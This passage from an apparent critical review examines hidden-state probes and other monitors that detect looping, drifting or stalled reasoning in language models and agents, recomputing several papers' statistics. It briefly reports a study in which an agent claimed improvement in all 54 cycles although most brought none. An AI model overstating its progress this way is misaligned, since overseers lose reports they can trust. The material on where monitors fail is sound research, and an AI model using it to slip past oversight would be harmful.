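However, the model must be allowed to continue after the cut to preserve accuracy. When the researchers scored the 7-billion-parameter model's cut responses at temperature 0.6 without a continuation, the share of correct answers fell from 89.8% to 78.2% on GSM8K, from 90.8% to 83.2% on MATH-500 and from 37.9% to 29.2% on AIME. The cuts had therefore interrupted many responses that would have reached the right answer, including almost a quarter of the correct ones on AIME. Letting the model continue restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

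The paper also leaves unclear how much of the saving depends on the classifier. Any rule that cut long responses and limited the rest to 4,000 tokens would save something, and the paper tests neither a cut at a fixed length nor one triggered by repeated text.

The classifier adds little running time. One prediction takes about 5 milliseconds, while the 7-billion-parameter model takes 39 milliseconds to write a token. Chunks average 32 tokens, so waiting for the classifier at every blank line would add about 0.4% to the running time. Running it while the model writes the next token would add almost nothing. Xie and colleagues calculated these overheads from separate timings and did not measure the whole system.

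### Comparing the text directly

Xie and colleagues consider the embedding model that produced the labels too slow to use as the monitor, because every chunk would have to pass through it and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of chunks.

The added computation is smaller than this suggests. At 32 tokens each, 1,000 chunks would fill the 32,000-token limit. Comparing every pair of their 384-number vectors takes about 192 million multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 7 billion to generate one token. The embedding model has about 300 times fewer parameters than the reasoning model, so running it once on each chunk should also add well under 1% to the computation.

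In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) used a much larger embedding model, with 600 million parameters, to compare each reasoning step with the one before as the text was being generated. This took only 0.4–1.1% of the running time on DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. When the system flagged redundant steps, it prompted the reasoning model for trial answers and normally stopped the reasoning only if those answers were confident and consistent.

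Across five models and five benchmarks, this system saved 26.2% of tokens on average without reducing accuracy. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model at temperature 0.6, it saved more than Word Salad Chopper on MATH-500 (39% vs. 11%) and AIME 2025 (30% vs. 20%), but less on GPQA-Diamond (4% vs. 14%). The comparison is loose because this system also aims to stop models that have found an answer but keep checking it.

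Min and colleagues trained their embedding model to recognise redundant reasoning. They point out that two steps can be about the same topic and still make progress, or can repeat the same check in different words. Word Salad Chopper's labels come from a general-purpose embedding model, which can misjudge both cases.

A fixed rule assigns those labels from the text, so a program that applied the rule directly would match them perfectly, while the classifier can only approximate the rule. The results therefore cannot show that hidden states reveal repetition better than text does. The remaining argument for the classifier is that it needs less computation, but the difference seems small.

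*Speculative Probing* provides somewhat better support for hidden states because GPT-5.4, rather than a text-matching rule, labelled its traces. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the same text without any training examples and scored 51.5%, far below the probes and about the same as guessing. GPT-5.4 also had only the text, so the text contained the information, but the smaller model could not extract it.

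Xie and colleagues also reject penalties on repeated tokens because these make accuracy too volatile. A frequency penalty, which grows each time a token recurs, cut the score on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%. But a presence penalty, which is the same however often a token has occurred, lowered scores by at most one point on GSM8K and MATH-500, and raised them by about four points on AIME and five on GPQA-Diamond. They do not report how much looping the presence penalty prevented, so it may still be a good alternative.

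### Do models repeat themselves "self-knowingly"?

The paper's title describes the models as repeating themselves "self-knowingly", and its text calls them "self-aware" because the classifier can distinguish word salad from normal reasoning. These descriptions go further than the evidence. Hidden states are likely to reflect many properties of the preceding text, including repetition. The classifier's success shows that this information is present, but not that the model uses it, let alone recognises its reasoning as useless.

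The classifier reads the layer that determines the next-token probabilities, so it may simply detect that the next token is nearly certain, as it is in an established loop. In normal reasoning, the paragraph after a blank line could begin in many ways. If so, the information the classifier detects does affect what the model does, but by keeping it in the loop. Comparing the classifier with next-token entropy at the blank line would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

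The classifier may also detect how far the response has progressed. *ROM* (2026), which tries to stop models from overthinking, tested its own probe for this. The probe was trained on 61 responses from Qwen3-8B to distinguish the last 20 useful tokens from the first 20 redundant ones. A classifier given only each token's position did no better than chance. One that used single words and pairs of words was 63.4% accurate, while the probe was still 84.6% accurate after the researchers removed what those words could predict. In a larger test with 725 transitions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for a classifier based on wording. Hidden states can therefore contain information beyond position and simple word counts, at least for overthinking, but *Word Salad Chopper* does not include controls for either.

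To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and observe what the model does. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models* (2025) identified internal features associated with repetition, then induced repetition by stimulating them and reduced it by switching them off. This is good evidence that the features help cause repetition, but not that the model is aware of repeating itself. Xie and colleagues did not run even this kind of test on the pattern their classifier reads.

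The models' behaviour also gives little sign of self-awareness. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), researchers inserted irrelevant thoughts into models' reasoning, and the models tended to continue from them. Larger models sometimes recovered less well than smaller ones, even when told to re-evaluate their reasoning. The paper describes this as "far from a general 'meta-cognitive' awareness". This evidence is indirect because irrelevant thoughts are not loops, but the looping models behaved similarly at temperature 0. They usually kept repeating themselves even though the classifier could recognise the repetition.

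## The Cognitive Companion: a probe trained on 35 examples

In *The cognitive companion* (April 2026), Khan and Khan claim that hidden states reveal more than the text does, which the *Word Salad Chopper* results could not show. They argue that entropy and Fourier methods work at the level of tokens and so miss an agent that repeats the same point in new words, whereas a probe on hidden states works at the level of meaning.

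This is true of Fourier methods, which need matching tokens, but whether it is true of entropy is an open question. Khan and Khan compared the probe only with a language model judge and with no monitor, not with an entropy or periodicity detector.

### How the Companion works

In "The Cognitive Companion", a companion is a monitor that runs alongside an agent and gives it guidance when its reasoning seems to be going wrong. Most of the experiments use Gemma 4 E4B as the agent. According to Google DeepMind, this model has 42 layers and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters, or 8 billion including large tables used only for lookups.

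One version of the Companion prompts Gemma to judge the agent's three most recent steps. Gemma returns a status (on track, looping, drifting or stuck), a reason and guidance. If the status is anything other than on track, the system inserts the guidance before the agent's next step.

The other version replaces the judge with a probe. The probe averages the hidden states of the last ten tokens at one layer, and a logistic regression turns the average into a probability that the reasoning has degraded. The system checks this probability every two steps and intervenes if it exceeds 0.55. Because the probe outputs only a number, it can signal when the agent needs guidance but can't supply the guidance itself.

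To get training labels, Khan and Khan ran the judge at every step, for eight steps per task. They merged looping, drifting and stuck into a single label, "degraded". This gave them 35 examples, 25 on track and 10 degraded.

The Cognitive Companion bases its probe on INSPECTOR, a method from *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but the two differ in two important ways. For INSPECTOR, Li, Zhang and colleagues had a Llama model answer maths and science questions, and a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, score the answers for qualities such as logic and fluency. They then gave the same evaluation prompts to small models and trained classifiers to predict DeepSeek's scores from the small models' hidden states. This worked much better than asking the small models for scores.

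Li and colleagues used labels from a stronger model and read the small model's hidden states while it processed a request to evaluate an answer. Khan and Khan used labels from the agent's own model and read its hidden states while it worked on the task. A model may represent the quality of an answer more clearly when asked to judge it than when writing it.

### An AUROC from about 50 comparisons

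Khan and Khan trained a separate probe at each of four layers and tested each probe by cross-validation. This method splits the examples into several parts, called folds, and tests the probe on each fold after training it only on the others.

| Layer | AUROC on training examples | Cross-validated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| 28 | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| 34 | 1.000 | 0.720 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.720 |

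The perfect training scores mean nothing, because each probe has far more weights than examples.

The best cross-validated score, 0.840, comes from very few comparisons. All four scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with five-fold cross-validation. Each fold would contain two degraded and five healthy examples, giving 10 pairs per fold and 50 in all. The probe at layer 28 would then have ranked 42 of the 50 pairs correctly, only three more than the probe at layer 20.

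For 10 degraded and 25 healthy examples, a standard formula for AUROC uncertainty gives a 95% range of about 0.67 to 1. This range is too narrow because it ignores the choice of the best layer out of four. Varoquaux (2017) warned in *Cross-validation failure* that brain-imaging researchers often underestimate such errors, which are still about ±10 percentage points with 100 examples.

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. At eight steps per task, 35 examples could come from as few as five runs, and steps from the same run share a topic and much of their wording. If steps from the same run were split between the training and test folds, the probe could score well by recognising the task. For instance, if most of the degraded steps came from a discussion of one paradox, a probe that recognised only that paradox would appear to detect degraded reasoning.

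A second data collection produced 32 examples, of which only three were degraded. Khan and Khan report that the cross-validated AUROC was undefined, since at least two of the five folds would have no degraded example to rank. Their main experiment on six tasks comes from this second session, so its probe seems to have learned from only those three degraded examples. If so, the AUROC of 0.840 describes a different probe from the one that guided the agent.

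For comparison, *Speculative Probing* trained its detectors of repetitive reasoning on about 4,950 examples, roughly 140 times as many.

### Effects on six tasks

The main experiment used two tasks in each of three categories. Khan and Khan expected the agent to loop on the Liar Paradox and the Ship of Theseus, which have no agreed solution, and to drift on open-ended questions about consciousness and designing a startup. They expected fewer problems with choosing a database and designing an algorithm, which have a clear end point. The agent attempted each task three times each with no companion, with the judge and with the probe.

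Gemma itself then scored each step from 0 to 10 for relevance, progress and coherence. Khan and Khan report the differences as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score with companion} - \text{mean score without}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

A value of +1 means that the companion raised the average by one standard deviation.

| Task | Category | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar Paradox | loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 |
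| Ship of Theseus | loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | drift-prone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | drift-prone | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Mean (standard deviation) | | +0.047 (0.658) | +0.471 (0.893) |

The probe's mean of +0.471 falls to +0.16 without the Liar Paradox task. If the six tasks were a random sample of the tasks an agent might face, the 95% range for the true mean would be about −0.6 to +1.5, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

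Each effect is also based on only three runs per condition, which makes it very unstable. The value −0.82 appears three times in the table. If the three runs without a companion scored 9, 9 and 10, and the three with one all scored 9, the means would differ by 0.33, the pooled standard deviation would be 0.41, and $d$ would be −0.82. It would still be −0.82 if the run that scored 10 had scored 9.1, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. One slightly better run without a companion could therefore account for both results on the Ship of Theseus. This is an inference from the repeated value, which other sets of scores could also produce.

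Even the largest effect, 2.04, could be due to chance. If the probe made no difference and the scores followed a bell curve, three runs per condition would give an effect at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. At least one of six tasks would show such an effect about a third of the time.

Two other results suggest that much of the measured effect is noise. The probe learned to imitate the judge, yet its average effect was ten times as large as the judge's. Khan and Khan also saw cases where a companion never intervened but quality was similar to or better than in runs without one. They call this a "presence effect" and suggest three explanations: bias in Gemma's scoring of its own work, random variation, and some influence from starting up the companion. Only the first two are plausible for the probe, because a probe that reads hidden states and never intervenes cannot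 change what the agent writes.

### Category averages that don't match the tasks

Khan and Khan conclude that companions help on loop-prone and open-ended tasks but can do harm on structured ones. They propose switching the companion on or off according to the type of task. This conclusion relies on average effects for each category, and three of the six published averages do not follow from the task results:

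| Category | Judge, published | Judge, recomputed | Probe, published | Probe, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-prone | +0.37 | −0.06 | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| Drift-prone | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Structured | −0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.37 |

The overall means of +0.047 and +0.471 do follow from the task results, apart from rounding, so the mistakes are probably in the category averages.

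The corrected figures remove most of the support for the conclusion. On average, the judge had almost no effect on loop-prone or structured tasks. The probe's average effect was positive in all three categories, and its only negative result was on the Ship of Theseus, one of the tasks the paper recommends it for. Each category has only two tasks, so the corrected averages don't establish a different pattern either.

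### Repetition measured by shared words

According to the paper's summary, the judge reduced repetition by 52–62% on loop-prone tasks. The 52% figure comes from a first experiment with two sessions on the Liar Paradox, one without a companion and one in which the judge intervened once. Average repetition was 0.367 without the companion and 0.176 with it. Both sessions completed the task, and Gemma gave the one without a companion 8.8 out of 10, so any looping there was mild.

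The larger experiment did not confirm this benefit. Across the six tasks, the judge's average effect on repetition was +0.014, which is practically zero. The probe's average effect was −0.646, which means less repetition, but the standard deviation was 1.002.

Khan and Khan measured repetition by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that two consecutive steps share by the number that appear in either. They chose it because it is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on a model, and they describe it as a conservative lower bound on semantic repetition. Two invented pairs of steps show why it is not:

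| First step | Next step | Shared words | Distinct words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel has to arrive before noon. | It must get there by midday. | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| The 8:10 train reaches Leeds at 11:40. | The 9:10 train reaches Leeds at 12:40. | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |

The first pair repeats an idea but scores zero. The second makes progress, because it rules out the later train, but scores 0.56. The measure can therefore be too low or too high. It also compares only neighbouring steps, so it can miss a loop in which the agent alternates between "the sentence is true" and "the sentence is false", which is how Khan and Khan expected the agent to loop on the Liar Paradox.

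Measuring repetition by shared words makes it harder to defend the claim that the probe works at the level of meaning. If shared words are a good measure of the agent's loops, a monitor could count them as the agent writes, without access to hidden states. If not, the fall in repetition doesn't show that the agent looped less often.

Guidance can also lower the measure without helping, because the agent is likely to use some of the instruction's new words in its next step. Separating the effect of good timing from the effect of new text would require giving some runs the same guidance at random steps, much as Khalid and colleagues compared their entropy-based resets with random ones. Khan and Khan did not include such runs.

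### What the probe may have learned

The AUROC of 0.840 measures agreement with Gemma's own judgements, which no person or other model checked. If Gemma misclassifies careful revisiting of earlier steps as a loop, a probe that matched its judgements perfectly would make the same error.

The paper also merges looping, drifting and stuck into one label, although an agent that drifts off the subject is doing nearly the opposite of one that repeats itself. With only 10 degraded examples, the probe might detect one of these failures well and the others hardly at all, and the paper gives no separate score for loops.

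A probe trained to predict a single label can detect some kinds of failure better than others. In a larger study, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen3 models would get hard maths problems wrong. They then resumed the models' reasoning from many intermediate points to test whether the models could still reach a correct answer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 47% of wrong answers when the model could have recovered at every point tested, but 81% when the chance of recovery disappeared partway through. A differently trained probe reading the same hidden states ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

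Subhnil and colleagues also compared their probes with a classifier that used only the text, a kind of comparison missing from *The cognitive companion*. The classifier used 11 features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while the probes had 0.81 on both. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would have to beat the classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and neither probe did. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, however, so the hidden states were of some use. The task was to predict wrong answers rather than loops, but the result shows that hidden states may contribute little to an AUROC slightly above 0.8.

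Step position is another simple baseline, since agents may degrade more often late in a run. When Subhnil and colleagues tried to locate the step after which a model could no longer recover, no individual probe they tested was more accurate than a rule based only on reasoning length.

### No measured benefit in smaller models

Khan and Khan also tested companions on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with three tasks each. The companions intervened 1.2 and 0.8 times on average, but the measured change in quality was zero for both models. Repetition was almost unchanged in Qwen (+0.006) and fell by 0.121 in Llama. Khan and Khan suggest that models of this size may be unable to act reliably on guidance.

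The quality score in this experiment was based mainly on response length and simple checks for completeness. An average change of exactly zero may mean the score was too crude to register any difference. Li and colleagues found that the hidden states of a model with 1.7 billion parameters predicted a stronger model's judgements well, so small models may still contain the information a probe needs. If there is a minimum size for companions to be useful, the obstacle may be what the model does after the alarm.

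### What "zero measured overhead" covers

The judge took up about 10–11% of the running time. The probe added no measurable time, which is plausible because the agent computes its hidden states anyway.

The figure is the time spent on the companion divided by the total time for the agent and the companion. It therefore leaves out the time spent creating the training labels, for which the judge had to run at every step. If guidance makes the agent write more, the extra time counts as the agent's, which would lower the companion's percentage. Monitoring a different model would also require new labels and a new probe, because a probe trained on one model's hidden states generally doesn't work on another's.

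Other methods also require little extra computation. *Speculative Probing* reuses a small component that many recent models already have for predicting several tokens ahead, and estimates that each additional classifier adds less than 1% to the computation. Counting shared words would require even less.

### The authors' own account

Khan and Khan describe the work as a feasibility study and acknowledge many of these weaknesses: the small, unbalanced set of examples, the labels and quality scores from the agent's own model, the overlap between training and test tasks, the focus on one main model, and the lack of significance tests. They say these problems "substantially narrow" their claims. A software error also prevented the planned statistical comparison of the three conditions.

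The Cognitive Companion is less careful in citing earlier research. Five of its 15 bibliography entries have placeholders instead of identifiers, including those for SpecRA and ERGO. The ERGO entry also gives the wrong authors and wrongly expands the name as "Entropy-based Real-time Generation Oversight". The INSPECTOR entry has the wrong title and authors. These mistakes matter because the paper mainly contrasts its approach with methods that it describes but did not run.

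The paper's opening figure is also misleading. It gives rates of "up to 30%" for looping, drifting and getting stuck on hard tasks, a number that seems to come from Pipis and colleagues. Their 30% covers only verbatim loops in one small model under greedy decoding. Khan and Khan ran Gemma at a temperature of 1, which makes such loops much rarer.

Khan and Khan propose collecting at least 200 examples of each class, using an outside judge or human labels, and testing the probe on other models and on tasks such as programming and tool use. These changes would give a much better estimate of the probe's accuracy. They do not propose running an entropy or periodicity detector on the same examples, although that comparison is necessary to support their central claim.

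## Similar hidden states in code repair: stuck or finished

The probes in *Word Salad Chopper* and *The cognitive companion* needed labelled training examples. A monitor can avoid training by comparing a model's current hidden state with its earlier ones, on the theory that a looping model keeps returning to similar states. An independent researcher tried this on code repair in *Hidden-State Signals in Iterative LLM Repair*, a 2026 post on the Hugging Face forum. Similarity was high both when the model was stuck and when it had settled on a correct solution.

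### A program with five linked bugs

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, repeatedly tried to repair an LRU cache, a store of limited size that discards the least recently used item to make room. The program had five interdependent bugs and seven blocks of tests.

Every 50 tokens, the monitor saved the newest token's hidden state at layer 27, close to the last of the model's 28 layers. It compared this state with all those saved before it and kept the highest cosine similarity:

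$$m_t = \max_{s<t} \cos(h_t, h_s)$$

The monitor searches the whole history, so it can detect when the model returns to an idea it dropped long ago. But a longer history makes a close match more likely. The number of earlier states to match grows from two for the third saved state to 40 for the 41st, so the score tends to rise with length even in a healthy run. The threshold therefore has to be based on healthy runs of similar length.

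The 50-token interval makes the monitor a poor detector of verbatim loops. *Circular Reasoning* found state collapse in such loops, which makes hidden states nearly identical at the same point in successive cycles. But the monitor returns to the same point only every 300 tokens if the cycle is 60 tokens long, and every 2,350 tokens if it is 47 tokens long. A search for repeated text would usually be faster, so the monitor is mainly of interest for loops that change their wording.

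In several runs, hidden-state similarity rose before the output began to loop. In two reproducible cases, it was high while text detectors for repeated phrases and code blocks found nothing. The author concluded that the model was looping internally even though its outputs differed.

This is what a detector of semantic loops should do, but two cases show only that it can happen. The post doesn't give a false positive rate, an average lead time or independent labels for the loops. If similarity was often high in healthy runs too, some cases like these would occur by chance. The text detectors were also fairly simple, and a program that ignored variable names, or recorded which tests failed after each attempt, might have caught both cases.

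Stronger models get stuck in similar ways. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave models including GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 five passes at repairing code. They solved most of the recoverable problems in the first two passes. After that, they tended to repeat similar edits in the same places without making progress, and more reasoning made most of the models worse.

### Why a solved task can look the same

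A model that has found the right program has little reason to change it, so its later states resemble its earlier ones. A made-up example shows how completely the score can hide the difference. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of 3,584, so that each state is an arrow on a page. Two runs start with the same arrow. One turns left towards a correct program and the other turns right towards a dead end, and both turn less each time:

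| Saved state | Run A: direction | Run A: tests passed | Run B: direction | Run B: tests passed | Highest similarity, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 2 of 7 | 0° | 2 of 7 | – |
| 2 | 40° left | 4 | 40° right | 3 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 60° left | 6 | 60° right | 3 | 0.940 |
| 4 | 70° left | 7 | 70° right | 3 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 75° left | 7 | 75° right | 3 | 0.996 |

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two arrows. In both runs, the closest earlier arrow is always the previous one, and the successive angles are 40°, 20°, 10° and 5°, so the similarity curves are identical. An alarm set at 0.98 would go off at the fourth state in both runs, just as run A passes its last test.

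The score measures how close a hidden state is to earlier states in the same run, but discards where the state lies. The full hidden state might still contain the missing information. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe used the hidden state of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the end of a programming problem, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the code would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 after the researchers removed the influence of prompt length, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

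The probe may mostly have detected how hard each problem was, which wouldn't help distinguish two attempts at the same problem. The study also looked for a change in the hidden state that marks a successful repair, but the model made too few successful repairs to test this.

### Acting on the signal

The forum post also describes an experiment that inserted prompts when similarity was high. Two of eight runs succeeded with these interventions and three of eight without them. The post attributes the lower success rate to interrupting good and bad states alike. That is plausible, but the results are no evidence for it, because a difference of one is the smallest possible when two equal groups have five successes in total. If the interventions really lowered the success rate from 37.5% to 25%, an 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 210 runs with interventions and 210 without.

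Even a large experiment would test the signal and the intervention together. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows how much depends on the intervention. If 50 of 100 runs would succeed when left alone, a monitor that flags 45 of the 50 failures and 5 of the 50 successes is 90% accurate. Restarting all 50 flagged runs loses 5 successes if restarts never work. If restarts work 80% of the time, 40 of the flagged runs succeed instead of 5, a net gain of 35.

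The study also covered 130 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Restarting after 16 calls seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 percentage points, but the gain came from a single failed attempt. For a second model, restarting at the same point lowered the estimated success rate by 42.29 points.

The forum experiment then tested a second signal, which combined token entropy with the confidence margin (the gap in probability between the most likely token and the runner-up). The aim was to detect regressions, changes that break something that used to work. The AUROC was about 0.59, only a little better than guessing. Detecting regressions is also not the same problem as telling a finished run from a stuck one.

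The author eventually preferred a controller that keeps the best version of the program found so far. It doesn't have to predict anything and protects against a common way of losing progress. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) gave models correct programs along with error reports from older versions. In one task, the correct program shifted letters by 4 places, but the outdated report came from a version that shifted them by 12. A 7-billion-parameter model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. A controller that kept the best version would have saved the correct program. But it wouldn't help a model that keeps proposing the same wrong repair, because it doesn't generate new repairs itself.

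### Agents that settle too early

The same ambiguity appears in a larger study of agents that answer questions by searching for documents. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta (2026) examines premature commitment, in which an agent settles early on one reading of the evidence and defends it for the rest of the run. Mehta compares separate runs at the same step, whereas the forum experiment compared different moments in one run.

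Llama 3.1 70B attempted 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from several documents, ten times each at a temperature of 0.5. For each question, Mehta took the hidden state at the end of the fourth step in every run and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs (45 pairs if all ten runs got that far). High similarity was meant to indicate that the model had settled. Mehta compared this similarity with how much the number of steps varied between runs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Questions with more similar states tended to have less variation, with a correlation of −0.35 for Llama and −0.65 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

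A classifier then used the hidden states to label questions as consistent or inconsistent. Its best AUROC was 0.97, but only after Mehta had dropped the middle 60% of questions, leaving about 40 of the easiest to classify. The table compares this with a test in which every question counted and the dividing line was the median:

| What the classifier used | Llama, extremes only | Llama, all questions | Qwen, extremes only | Qwen, all questions |
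|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity at layer 40 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Similarity at each sampled layer | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Main components of the states at layer 40 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The version that scored 0.97 fell to 0.73 for Llama on all questions, and similarity at a single layer was barely better than guessing. The best scores on all questions, 0.85 and 0.88, came from different versions, so anyone using the monitor on a new model would have to find out which version works. The monitor also needs several runs of the same question. With three runs instead of ten, the AUROC on the extreme questions was 0.81.

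Much of the signal may come from what the agents read, since runs that retrieve similar documents will tend to have similar hidden states and behave similarly. Mehta measured how much the retrieved text overlapped in the first three steps, giving more weight to rare words. This overlap had a correlation of −0.63 with variation, much stronger than the hidden states' correlation. After Mehta controlled for the overlap, the hidden states had no additional predictive value.

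The monitor also does not indicate whether the agent is right. On the harder questions, Llama's average similarity was 0.90 when it had settled on the right answer and about 0.93 when it had settled on a wrong one. Qwen's averages were 0.95 and 0.97. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few questions, the comparison could have missed a small real difference.

In a further experiment, Mehta added a prompt after the third step telling the agent to commit to a strategy. A control prompt of the same length told it to carry on. The control prompt raised similarity from 0.922 to 0.979 without making the runs more consistent, so similarity can rise just because the runs share more text. This is a serious concern for code repair, where every attempt rewrites much the same program. The commitment prompt raised similarity to 0.995 and reduced variation by 28% compared with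 the control, but accuracy did not change.

### Stopping when drafts stop changing

Other systems treat convergence as a sign that the work is done, which is often reasonable. Min and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. In *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) regularly insert the marker that ends a model's reasoning and measure the entropy of the next token. Once this entropy stops changing, more reasoning usually doesn't improve accuracy. Stopping there reduced token use by 12–22% on two mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy. But accuracy can also level off at zero, when the model always gets a problem wrong. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, particularly when their answers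 are incorrect.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tries to deal with this by measuring quality as well. One agent, the writer, drafts an answer, another criticizes it, and the writer revises it, for up to six rounds. A small embedding model turns each draft $x_t$ into a vector $e_t$, and the program computes its distance from the previous draft:

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

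If the distance is below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, the drafts have stopped changing in meaning. A language model also scores each draft between 0 and 1 for qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the source documents. The paper's summary describes a rule that ends the revisions when the meaning has stopped changing and the quality has stopped improving.

The published code instead stops when either condition is met, so a rising quality score cannot keep the loop going once the drafts look alike. Results on 60 test questions from HotpotQA confirm this, because the full rule stopped earlier than the distance rule alone, which it could not have done if it required both conditions.

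| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Distance or quality | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved more. About 80% of the distances were below 0.06, so the rule often acted much like a fixed limit on rounds. The full rule used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because the judge had to score every draft.

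In the last row, choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785, so a good measure of quality could help a lot. Part of this gain is not real, because the judge was a noisy model with 8 billion parameters and the highest of six noisy scores is usually too high. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest score would still produce an apparent gain of about 0.11.

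Shrivastava acknowledges that HotpotQA is also a poor test of revision, because the first draft is often good enough. The experiment therefore gives little evidence for or against a rule that actually requires both conditions.

### Adding a measure of progress

In the example with the arrows, the test results separate the two runs immediately. The finished run has passed all seven tests, while the stuck run has passed three since its second saved state. *Beyond Memory* (2026) gives a formula for combining such information. It tracks three quantities for an agent: how persistently some requirement has remained unmet ($g$), how far progress has stalled ($s$), and how much the agent returns to earlier beliefs ($r$). With each between 0 and 1, the rule amounts to

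$$\text{trapping} = g \cdot \max(s, r)$$

A finished run has no unmet requirements, so $g = 0$ and the result is 0, however similar the states are. In the stuck run, $g$ and $s$ are both 1, so the result is 1. The formula uses the larger of $s$ and $r$ because an agent can stall without repeating itself, or repeat itself while its records show progress. Multiplying by $g$ alone would not be enough, because a hard requirement can stay unmet for a long time while the agent makes useful progress towards it.

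The measure of progress has to be independent of the agent's opinion of its work. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent make repeated changes whose real effect only a hidden simulation of users could measure. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought no improvement or made things worse. A stronger judge that read the full text and the changes did little better. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful. On a task where the text itself showed whether the work was correct, the same judge accepted no false improvements. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that a language model can measure progress well only when it has access to the evidence of success.

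In code repair, tests can help show whether a model is stuck or finished, but they can be too coarse. A model might correctly fix two of five linked bugs and still fail the same tests. *CUDABeaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for repairing programs that run on graphics processors, therefore uses several signs of stagnation. Two check whether the code exactly matches the last attempt or an earlier one. The others use the errors to detect a model that stays on the same bug or alternates between kinds of failure. *DUPLEX* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a repair has stagnated only if recent steps have produced no new evidence, no better understanding of the fault and no progress towards a working patch. Its monitor can then return both the code and the conversation to an earlier point, which removes the failed reasoning that might lead the model back to the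 same mistake.

For agents that search for information, *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) treats a lack of new documents as the main reason to stop and similar queries only as supporting evidence. Similarity of hidden states could play the same supporting role in code repair. When the test results have not changed for several attempts, high similarity would suggest that the model is repeating itself, and low similarity that it is still trying new ideas. The forum experiment had both the tests and the hidden states, but its author does not report trying this combination.

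## Tool-using agents: probes compared with records of actions

Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether hidden states add anything to the record of an agent's actions. In one, a probe wrongly predicted success for agents that never finished their task, while a simple measure of tool use identified about half of them. In the other, probes often predicted failure from an agent's first action, when its visible behaviour gave almost no sign of it.

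### Coding agents that never finish

*Tool-Entropy Collapse* (Vicentino, 2026) studied 99 runs by a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering problems. The agent succeeded in 40 runs and failed in 59.

A linear probe read the hidden state at layer 43 of the model's 64, just before each tool call, and had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.934. In 20 of the failures (34%, with a 95% range of 22% to 46%), however, its score for success stayed above 0.70 and typically ended at 1.000. The agent had nearly always produced a patch in these runs, but it never called the tool that ends the task and continued until its budget ran out, which Vicentino calls wandering.

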